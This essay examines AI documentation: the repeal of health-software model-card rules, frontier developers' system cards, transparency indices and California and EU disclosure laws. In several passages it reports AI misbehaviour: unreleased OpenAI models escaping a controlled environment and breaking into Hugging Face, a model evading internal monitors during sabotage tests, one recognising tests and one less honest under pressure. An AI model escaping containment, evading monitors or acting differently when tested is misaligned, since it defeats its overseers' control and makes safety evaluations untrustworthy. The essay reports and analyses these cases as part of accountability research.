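Much of this came from the companies that had to comply. The agency cited a letter from the vendors' trade association for both the claim about clinicians' time and the complaint about unequal treatment. The letter was dated 16 April 2025, when the attributes had been available for three and a half months. Vendors may well know how their customers use the software, but they also had an interest in ending the requirement.

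The complaint about unequal treatment concerns fairness between companies, so it would hold even if every hospital read every card. Extending the requirement would have resolved it just as well as repeal, if the agency had had the power. The claim that nobody used the attributes is the one that matters for other kinds of AI documentation, because critics could make it about almost any of them.

### Whether anyone opened the attributes

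The attributes had been available for just under a year when the agency published its proposal, hardly long enough to judge a ten-year forecast of savings. Many hospitals would have chosen their predictive tools before 2025 and had no reason to look again until they bought or updated one. Researchers would also have needed time to get data from hospitals, analyse it and publish.

The phrase "publicly available" also limits the claim a good deal. Hospitals and vendors hold the software's usage records, and nobody had to publish how often users opened the attributes. The agency didn't mention asking vendors for those figures.

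The agency did use vendors' figures elsewhere in the same proposal. Certified vendors publish yearly results from testing their software in real use, and the agency cited the 2024 results for a function that helps clinicians combine medication lists from different providers. Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications, and clinicians using Oracle Health's software were rejecting 2.69 million outside medication entries a month. Vendors can therefore count fairly detailed user actions when they want to.

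Real-world testing results for 2025, the first year the attributes were required, were not due in time for the proposal. eClinicalWorks' *Real World Testing* (2026), which covers the company's 2025 tests, is dated January 2026. The agency was also asking for less testing. Elation Health's *2025 Real World Testing Results Report* leaves out 13 criteria because the agency had said it would not enforce them, but decision support isn't one of the 13.

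Proof of heavy use might not have prevented the removal of the attributes. The agency proposed removing the medication function because so many people used it, reasoning that vendors would keep a popular feature without a rule requiring it. It could have made the same argument about a popular model card. High use and low use can each be a sound reason for repeal in a particular case, but if both count in favour of it, the figures can't have had much influence on the decision.

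Still, the lack of evidence became more telling during the two-month public comment period, because anyone who wanted to keep the requirement knew exactly what the agency was looking for. A log showing that staff at one hospital had opened the attributes would have disproved the "single doctor, nurse, or administrator" claim. A committee that had turned down a tool because of its card would have been much stronger evidence for keeping the requirement. Neither of the two detailed letters discussed below, from the hospitals' association and from California, includes such a case. No published study seems to have measured how hospitals used the attributes.

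### The readers the agency had in mind

In HTI-1, the agency had assumed that the attributes would be valuable both to organisations deciding whether to implement a tool and to professionals, including clinicians, deciding whether to use it. But a clinician who gets an alert mid-shift has a patient to examine and can do very little with a paragraph about training data. That information is more useful to a committee deciding whether to switch the alert on for the whole hospital, because the committee can ask whether the developer tested the alert on similar patients and can refuse it.

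A model card could affect a hospital's decision even if few people read it, as with the bank's credit officer who has a veto. If only a committee of five reads the card before activating a sepsis alert in a hospital with 2,000 clinicians, a survey of bedside staff would find almost no awareness of it, even though everyone who took part in the decision had read it. Disclosures generally have few readers, and consumers accept privacy policies without reading them, but a hospital committee is paid to check things for people who don't have the time.

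This answers the argument that a document has no value if clinicians don't open it, but it doesn't fully answer the agency's claim, which also covered administrators. To show that the card worked as intended, its defenders would need evidence that committees read the attributes, and preferably that some chose differently as a result.

### Replies from hospitals and California

The American Hospital Association (2026), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, asked the agency to keep the requirement. Hospitals had told the association that the requirement was one of the few transparency standards that helped them buy and implement AI tools. WEDI, a health information group, reported that physicians found the decision-support criterion valuable.

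The hospitals' testimony is somewhat credible because they are the customers and their association supported much of the deregulation in the same proposal. But it is second-hand and includes no figures or examples of a purchase that model cards changed. Hospitals also had little reason to give up free information that vendors paid to prepare.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sent the longest reply. In August 2022, his office had begun asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally couldn't see how vendors had modelled the data, because the vendors treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced or worsened bias.

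The inquiry began more than two years before the source attributes became available, so it is better evidence that hospitals needed a model card than that they used one. The attributes are also a limited remedy, because vendors write them and a hospital that reads them still relies on the vendor's assessment. But they give the hospital specific claims about data and performance, which it can question or test, instead of a general assurance.

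Bonta also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies that promotes its own model card. In the coalition's March 2025 survey of its members, about 90 per cent of the more than 150 respondents rated transparency in AI as important. The survey is little help in judging whether hospitals use model cards. The respondents included technology companies and academics as well as health systems, all had joined a group committed to the responsible use of AI, and it is easy to agree that transparency is important. The coalition's deployment of its card in 36 health systems is more relevant, since it shows that some hospitals were willing to take part without a federal rule, but Bonta doesn't say what they did with the cards.

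His best argument is that model cards help hospitals meet a legal duty they already have. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, a health provider must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its decision tools use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs. A hospital can hardly do this for a vendor's model without information from the vendor, so it has a reason to read the card even if no clinician is curious about the model.

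Bonta accepted that some providers have trouble using the cards, but saw this as a reason to revise the cards. He also recognised that a card can mislead, and mentioned a 2024 settlement between Texas and a health AI company over false claims about its products. On innovation, he argued that hospitals adopt AI more readily when they trust it. That is plausible, but he had no more data to support it than the agency had for the opposite view.

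### What the examples of biased tools suggest

The letter's examples of harmful tools support its case less than they seem to. The best known comes from a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm used predicted medical costs as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

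A good card would have shown that the model predicted cost. Lu and colleagues found that all 12 of Epic's briefs defined their model's output, so vendors are willing to disclose this. But the reader would also have had to realise that cost was a poor measure of need for some patients. Fairness results by race would have helped only if the developer had compared the scores with how ill patients were, because a comparison with actual costs could have made the model look fair.

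The University of California, San Francisco, reported that its staff used a tool that predicted missed appointments when deciding whether to book two patients into the same slot, and that poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often. The harm came partly from how the hospital used the predictions. A vendor's card could warn against this use, but the hospital would have to check its own bookings to see who was being double-booked.

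Bonta's footnotes also include Epic's sepsis model, whose brief was one of the 12 that Lu and colleagues reviewed. Outside researchers published an evaluation of the model in 2021, and in October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model after criticism of its false alarms. Both happened before HTI-1, and independent testing seems to have done more than the vendor's brief to expose the problem. Cards could still make such testing easier by giving hospitals a performance figure to check against their own patients. If that's their main use, how many hospitals run the check matters more than how many people open the card.

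### What the final rule removed

The agency released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026, having retreated from much of its proposal (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). It removed 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, revised seven and left the other 39 unchanged. It kept the privacy and security criteria, as the American Hospital Association had asked, but repealed the model card requirement as proposed.

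According to Pennic, the repeal ends the HTI-1 requirements for vendors of predictive tools to display source attributes, keep them up to date and carry out risk management. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by GAO, the congressional audit office, lists the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the requirements will have lasted almost exactly two years.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the model cards opposed removing them. Some said that the people who use the cards work in hospital governance, procurement and safety teams. The agency acknowledged the value of transparency but answered that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

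The first part of this answer is plausible, but it doesn't address the objection, because the commenters had not claimed that clinicians read the cards during care. The last part is also weak. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule. That rule still requires hospitals to look for discriminatory inputs, which the agency no longer requires vendors to reveal, and Bonta said hospitals would find the rule harder to follow without the cards.

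The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year in perpetuity. This estimate covers every change in the rule, so it can't be compared with the $3 billion that the agency once expected from better sepsis tools. The vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), said it was pleased that the agency had adopted a number of its recommendations.

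### What happens without the requirement

Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, ask for them again with every model update, and monitor the tools. A large hospital system with its own data scientists and lawyers can probably do this. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody to read the information. Vendors could also charge extra for the documentation. The American Hospital Association, commenting on other features in the proposal, warned that vendors often charge extra for whatever certification doesn't require.

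Vendors might also keep the cards voluntarily, because they have already collected the information and built the displays, and removing them would take some work. Keeping the attributes accurate as the models change is more work than leaving the displays in place, so some cards will probably stay on the screen and slowly go out of date.

The agency looked mainly for effects that came from people reading the model cards, and nobody seems to have checked whether the rule affected the companies that write them. Researchers could look for signs of this by repeating the review by Lu and colleagues on Epic's current briefs and comparing them with the 2021 briefs. Vendors complained that the rule did not cover companies outside the certification programme, but those companies could serve as a comparison group.

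## System cards from frontier developers

Nobody could show that anyone had opened the model cards that hospital vendors had to write. System cards from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, can take hours to read, but outsiders start criticizing them in detail on the day of release. It is much harder to find a release that changed because of a card.

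### Two cards from September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Each company published its system card on the day of release. The table compares Anthropic's card with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated length | 60,000 words | 38,000 words |
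| Reading time at 240 words a minute | 4 hours 10 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Alignment and monitorability | about 49 pages | about 50 pages |
| Training data and methods | under 1 page | about 1 page |

The lengths are estimates based on character counts, and 240 words a minute is a normal pace for ordinary non-fiction. Tables and test descriptions take longer to read. Between June and November, someone following only these two companies also had cards to read for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. The Fable 5 card is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page on a software company's documentation site.

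Few people need to read either card in full. OpenAI's opens with a seven-point overview of fewer than 1,000 words, which OpenAI also published separately, and Anthropic's has a four-page summary.

Alignment here means whether the model does what its developer and users intend, especially when it works on its own. Monitorability means whether people can catch misbehaviour, mainly by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Anthropic also devotes about 31 pages to catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, 40 to the model's capabilities and 27 to its possible welfare. It gives around three pages to the main benchmark for bias, the problem model cards were designed to address.

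Both cards contain results that make the company look bad. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 handles single harmful requests somewhat worse than its recent models and is less honest under pressure. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A developer that wanted only to look compliant would have little reason to volunteer these results, so the simplest version of the checkbox criticism doesn't fit these cards.

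### How much outsiders can check

The developer writes the card and runs most of the tests. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, and outside groups such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, ran some. OpenAI's card includes evaluations by Apollo Research, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's card also has a section in which Claude reviews the alignment assessment, but this review isn't independent because Claude is the model being assessed.

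Readers usually can't repeat the in-house tests, so they have to take the scores on trust. One test set in the Astra card uses difficult examples from OpenAI's own user traffic. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a biology test in that card uses 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. There are good reasons to keep such material secret, since conversations may be private and a model could learn the answers to a published test.

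Readers also can't reliably compare scores across system cards. OpenAI warns that its test data and grading methods change, so scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models. The safest comparisons are therefore those that OpenAI chooses to publish.

OpenAI acknowledges in its overview of GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a 99 per cent safety score may be accurate but tell users little about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

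In *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, Samadi (2026) argues that system cards mix kinds of evidence that support different claims. A benchmark supports a claim about one task. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, can reveal a weakness but can't establish that there are no others. A statement that an internal safety group reviewed the release shows only that the company followed a process. Samadi worries that fluent prose can make all three sound like one conclusion about safety. Power would recognise the problem with the internal review, since the reader learns that a control exists but not how well it works.

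### Two completeness scores that disagree

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 items. These include the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, its risks, and what happens after its release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition by Wan, Klyman and colleagues. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

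Changes to the index may explain part of that fall. The 2025 edition added items on data acquisition and other subjects, and covered companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Wan and colleagues still conclude that transparency got worse. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14.

The *AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, puts xAI in its top group, with about 80 per cent, but the Stanford index puts it near the bottom. Two differences in method account for the gap. The *Atlas* gives 45 per cent of its marks to critical risks and safety tests and only 15 per cent to training data, so a company that publishes safety results but says little about its data can score well. The *Atlas* team also searched only public sources, whereas they describe the May 2024 edition of the Stanford index as using information from the developers themselves.

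*Atlas* drew its list of items from a review of documents for five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face cards. These used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage, 52 for evaluation and 38 for training. A program then searches the web for each item, and three language models independently label what it finds as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The majority label is used. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

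Each item is worth four points per model, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. They lost 148 points (74 per cent) on deception, 124 (62 per cent) on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 (58 per cent) on child safety.

These are large gaps, but the weights affect the ranking. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is worth only two points per model. It could lose at most 100 points across the 50 models, so it would rank behind all three even if no developer had mentioned it. The 50 models also include vision models, and a deception test makes little sense for software that only labels images.

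*Atlas* reports validating the program by running it on several kinds of model. That shows the program can handle different formats, but checking whether its labels are right would require comparing them with a careful human reader's.

Even perfect labels would not show that a reported number is wrong. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the original run incorrectly. A program that checks for detailed results would have given the same mark before and after the correction. It would also give full marks to a test that the developer considers inconclusive.

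### Late and missing cards

In July 2023, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that promised the White House they would publish a report on each significant new model that went beyond the existing frontier, covering its safety tests. The wording left the companies to judge which models qualified.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a card, although it was one of the strongest models in the world. Tulsee Doshi, a Google product leader, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April and a fuller one later that month. By then people had been using the model for weeks, and calling it experimental did not reduce any risks it posed to them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a separate promise on transparency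 made at a summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and never wrote a system card for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it wouldn't get one because it wasn't a frontier model. That was a fairer argument than Google's, because OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models. OpenAI posted some safety scores for GPT-4.1 on a web page the following month, but developers could use the model before they could see those scores.

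A system card may also cover only some versions of a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. Pro versions usually use more computing power on each answer, so they may be able to do things that the tested version can't.

Developers appear to have published system cards more promptly for the flagship releases of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company launched the models that day. California and the European Union now require some disclosure, so publication is no longer entirely voluntary.

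### Who reads them

Samadi lists users, policymakers, safety researchers, journalists and corporate customers among the intended readers of system cards. There is some evidence that most of these groups read the cards, though it usually covers only one part of a card.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, comes closest to reading whole cards and publishes long reviews of them, but even he skips a good deal. He writes that many things "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as one would expect. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports no meaningful differences from earlier versions in the training section of the Fable 5.2 card. If he is right about why the predictable material is included, developers write parts of the cards for a future lawsuit or inquiry and would include them even if nobody read them at launch.

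Specialists read the part of a system card that covers their own subject. Turner spent a weekend on the biology section of the GPT-6.2 card, pages 7 to 22. Journalists tend to report the risk ratings and the most worrying admission. EconoTimes built a story on the rating for AI self-improvement, and *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) led with OpenAI's own disclosure of a loss of visibility into Astra's reasoning.

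Companies that buy AI may learn what system cards contain second-hand. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an industry analysis, draws on the card to tell corporate buyers that the best capabilities they can buy off the shelf are deliberately a step behind what the developers have. This advice is useful, but it isn't evidence that a buyer chose differently. Rival developers read at least the numbers. Anthropic says its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' published results or public leaderboards.

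Government institutes need a system card less than any other reader because they often know some of its contents already, but they also have more power to act on it. The UK institute tested Astra before OpenAI published the card, and US officials had seen the plans for GPT-5.6 before its launch.

### Corrections after publication

Change logs make it possible to look for effects through readers, though they rarely identify who noticed a problem.

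A day after publishing its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation from an older model that it had wrongly attributed to the new one. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an AI welfare research group, to match the latest version of the group's report. Eleos was the party most likely to notice the second mistake, but Anthropic may have worked from a draft and always planned to update the passage.

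The log for Claude Fable 5 is similar. Two days after release, Anthropic added credit for a contribution by CAIS, an AI safety nonprofit, and corrected the setting at which the model had done best on a business simulation. Neither change affects how anyone should use the model.

In the same card, Anthropic described safeguards that would deliberately make Fable 5 less effective at helping people build frontier language models, without showing users when this happened. A reader posted the passage on the forum Hacker News on the day of release. Two days later, Anthropic noted in its change log that the published description covered the "initial version" of these safeguards, because the company had changed them.

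This is the best candidate for a case in which a card's readers got a product changed. Without the card, few people outside the company could have known about the invisible safeguard and objected to it. The timing doesn't prove that objections caused the change, since Anthropic's staff may have reconsidered independently.

OpenAI made larger changes to the Astra card on 9 September, six days after publication. It explained which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to a security incident. It also removed a chart it thought was confusing and added that the absence of observed failures didn't establish that the model was reliable in every setting. Outside reviewers similarly argued that OpenAI claimed more about alignment than its evidence supported. OpenAI was more honest about the card's limits in the revised version, but Astra had already been on sale for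 nearly a week.

Scrutiny can also affect the next card. Fable 5 returned in July after a US export-control order had forced Anthropic to suspend it, and some users thought it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that an outside testing company found the reason in a day. The model was unchanged, but a filter was passing the hardest tasks to an older one. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic put the restricted and less restricted versions in the same results table for the first time. A footnote attributed a gap of 5.1 percentage points on a coding test to cybersecurity safeguards that had blocked harmless tasks. Customers could now see how much the safeguards reduced performance, a problem first exposed by outside testing rather than by reading a card.

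The export-control order came on 12 June, three days after Anthropic published the Fable 5 card. The timing alone is weak evidence that officials acted on the card, since governments also get information directly from developers.

### Releases that changed before the card appeared

Developers restrict and modify models because of the kind of results that appear in system cards. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that the model could have given attackers previously unknown ways into essentially all major software, and calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public.

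Astra is a more complicated case because an accident came before the tests. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a controlled environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by tightening its controls on training and testing, and soon afterwards determined that Astra might reach "Critical". Under the company's risk policy, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

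That finding had practical consequences inside the company, which OpenAI describes in the card:

- It encrypted copies of the model and limited access to them.
- It monitored every use of Astra with tools and alerted staff who could stop the work.
- It required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and kept access narrow at first.
- It paused any work that did not meet the new rules.

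OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks. For customers, it added monitoring that takes a significant amount of computing power. These measures took time and money, so the risk policy had a real effect on what OpenAI did.

OpenAI had settled its release plan for Astra before anyone outside the company could read the system card that explained it. On 1 September, two days before the card was published, OpenAI announced that it would release Astra soon, that only a group of testers would initially get the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and that the card would give details of the safety tests at launch.

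Smaller fixes follow the same order. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into helping with harmful requests, so it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, then reported the problem and the change. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it was better at hacking, and accepted that its filters would block some harmless work.

Some decisions that might be credited to a system card result from the tests it reports. If Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview thoroughly but had no plans to publish anything, it would almost certainly still have kept the model from the public, because a wave of attacks on the world's software would have been just as bad. The GPT-6.2 fix is a more plausible example of a card influencing the company that wrote it, since a team that has to publish an embarrassing result has an extra reason to deal with it first. OpenAI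 hasn't said whether that reason mattered, and a company that cared about misuse would have wanted to make the fix anyway.

Some troubling results had little effect on decisions. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without its safety training could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored within the range associated with the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model had apparently reached the top of the test's scale and the targets were simulated people. Both criticisms are fair, but they also mean that the test couldn't have been the basis for a decision, because neither a high score nor a low one would have been conclusive.

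More broadly, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a new model has crossed a threshold, though he thinks it usually decides well. He agrees with the decision on biological risk for Fable 5.2 but wants to know what score would have changed it. He disagrees with the decision on automated AI research, citing a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. His review appeared on 11 November, two days after the release date on Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so he could only hope to influence the next decision.

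### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had worked on the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson's main complaint was about OpenAI's culture. He thought AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted standards closer to those of nuclear power. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable.

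OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) notes that the company had delayed a model release over safety concerns.

Both accounts can be true. The Astra card supports Robinson's description of trial and error, because OpenAI attributes its strict new controls on training and testing to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had published many system cards before the break-in, but none had led it to close the gap in time. The delays suggest that OpenAI slows down once it has seen a problem, whereas Robinson wanted it to be careful enough beforehand.

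The reports he worked on may still have been accurate. His resignation is better evidence about the conditions in which people wrote them. A team can record its tests faithfully and still have no time to ask what it failed to test, even though documentation is supposed to benefit its writers by prompting that question.

### Safety cases and release reviews

OpenAI has also proposed documents that come earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about the risks of going ahead. Other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use safety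 cases. OpenAI calls them an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make its own as rigorous, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

A system card can report 50 test results and leave readers to draw their own conclusions. The writer of a safety case has to connect the results to a conclusion, which makes missing evidence easier to spot. To argue that a model in training cannot reach the internet, for example, the writer has to list the ways it might do so, show what blocks each one, and explain how staff would notice if a block failed. If nobody has tested one of the blocks, the writer can discover this before launch, while there is still time to act on it.

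The format doesn't guarantee any of this. A company under pressure can write a persuasive argument for a decision it has already made, and a long safety case may be harder to challenge than a table of scores. Much depends on whether the reviewers know enough to find flaws in the argument and have the power to delay the work when they do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes something closer to a decision gate. The company now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. It paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI says a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

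Reviewing a model before staff use it may matter more than reviewing it before release. The Hugging Face break-in involved models that OpenAI hadn't released, so a system card published at launch would have come too late to prevent it. Employees also give models access to code and internal systems long before release.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the day before it described these reviews, after finding a weakness in the model and partly fixing it. That is consistent with an effective review process, but also with a team that would have launched on 17 November whatever the review found. The outcomes would differ only if a review found a problem that the team couldn't fix by the planned date.

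## Disclosure required by law in California and the European Union

For years, developers decided for themselves whether to publish a system card. The European Union began to require some documentation of general-purpose AI models in August 2025, and two California laws, SB 53 and AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model, but most allow fines if a document is missing or false.

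| Document | Who can read it | Duty starts | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (SB 53) | Anyone | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | Anyone | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| Summary of risks from internal use (SB 53) | California's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| Training-data summary (AB 2013) | Anyone | January 2026 | None in the law itself |
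| Model documentation (EU) | Regulators on request, and in part companies that build on the model | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Training-data summary (EU) | Anyone | August 2025 | Same |
| Technical documentation of high-risk systems (EU) | Regulators | December 2027 or August 2028 | Same |

### Safety frameworks and transparency reports under SB 53

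SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to frontier developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they consider those risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

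A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not cover a model that rejects too many young loan applicants or the face-recognition errors that led to model cards.

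The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it is then legally required to follow them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers' reports can be very short, because they need only items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in a system card, so the law mostly requires what they were already doing.

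SB 53 might not have stopped Google from releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before its model card. Under the law, a model isn't deployed if outsiders get it mainly to help develop or evaluate it, and Google had called that release experimental. A company could argue that an experimental release isn't a deployment, though that would be hard to sustain for a model that anyone could use for ordinary work.

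SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and the public never sees the summaries. The summaries could matter more than the public reports, because the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased. The office must review any reports of critical safety incidents it receives from developers, but the law doesn't require it to review the internal-use summaries, so they could go unread.

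Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty in court, and only from large developers. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's yearly revenue. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added an exemption for statements made in good faith.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported in mid-November that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress but had not passed.

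### Training-data summaries under AB 2013

AB 2013 covers far more developers than SB 53, because it applies to generative AI systems of any size that Californians can use. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that it covers systems released since January 2022. It also applies to anyone who substantially modifies an existing system. Each developer must post a high-level summary of its training data covering 12 items, including the data's sources and amount, whether any of it is copyrighted or personal, how the developer cleaned it, and when it was collected.

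AI CERTs, a certification company, names seven companies that published summaries by the deadline: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Stability, Midjourney and Character.AI. Several other major developers still hadn't published in early 2026, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki. Calculating a compliance rate would require a list of the developers that the law covers, which might include people who train an existing model further and post it on Hugging Face.

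The early summaries were short on detail. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the OpenAI and Anthropic filings as broad and well short of information about individual datasets. AI CERTs and the wiki report these answers:

| Required item | Answer | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | OpenAI: trillions of tokens | The rough scale |
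| Sources | OpenAI: publicly available sources, partners' data and user contributions | That users' material is included, but not which websites or partners |
| Copyright | Both: the data may include copyrighted material | Almost nothing |
| Personal information | Anthropic: present as a by-product of collecting public web content | That it is there and how it got there, but not whose it is |

The copyright answer is the weakest because developers have to disclose whether their data include protected material, and "may include" does not answer that. A reader could have guessed as much, since most recent writing on the web is under copyright.

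Anthropic's answer on personal information is better because it confirms something a reader might only have suspected. Anthropic also describes measures that make such information less likely to appear in the model's responses, which is different from removing it from the training data, though a hurried reader could easily confuse the two. OpenAI's mention of user contributions is also useful because it gives customers a reason to check their privacy settings. AI CERTs reports that Google's summary was similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and that Midjourney and Character.AI wrote less.

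Even complete answers would leave many readers without the information they need. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the goals of disclosure laws with the information the laws require, and calls the difference a specification gap. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book can't find out from a statement that the data include copyrighted books. She needs a way to submit a text and get a yes or no, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU's summary provides this.

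Shen and colleagues also say the laws are hard to enforce, because outsiders can rarely check a summary of training data against the model. A model can learn from a text without ever repeating it, so failing to extract the text is weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. Researchers have some methods for testing whether a developer used a particular document, but showing that a list of sources is complete is much harder. Testing the model also can't show whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to rely on complaints from consumers, data workers and data suppliers who know that a disclosure is wrong.

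AB 2013 has no enforcement mechanism or penalty of its own, as the law firm Davis+Gilbert points out. It also has no exemption for trade secrets, which Perkins Coie, another law firm, calls unusual. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", and PPC Land reports that it also objected to compelled speech.

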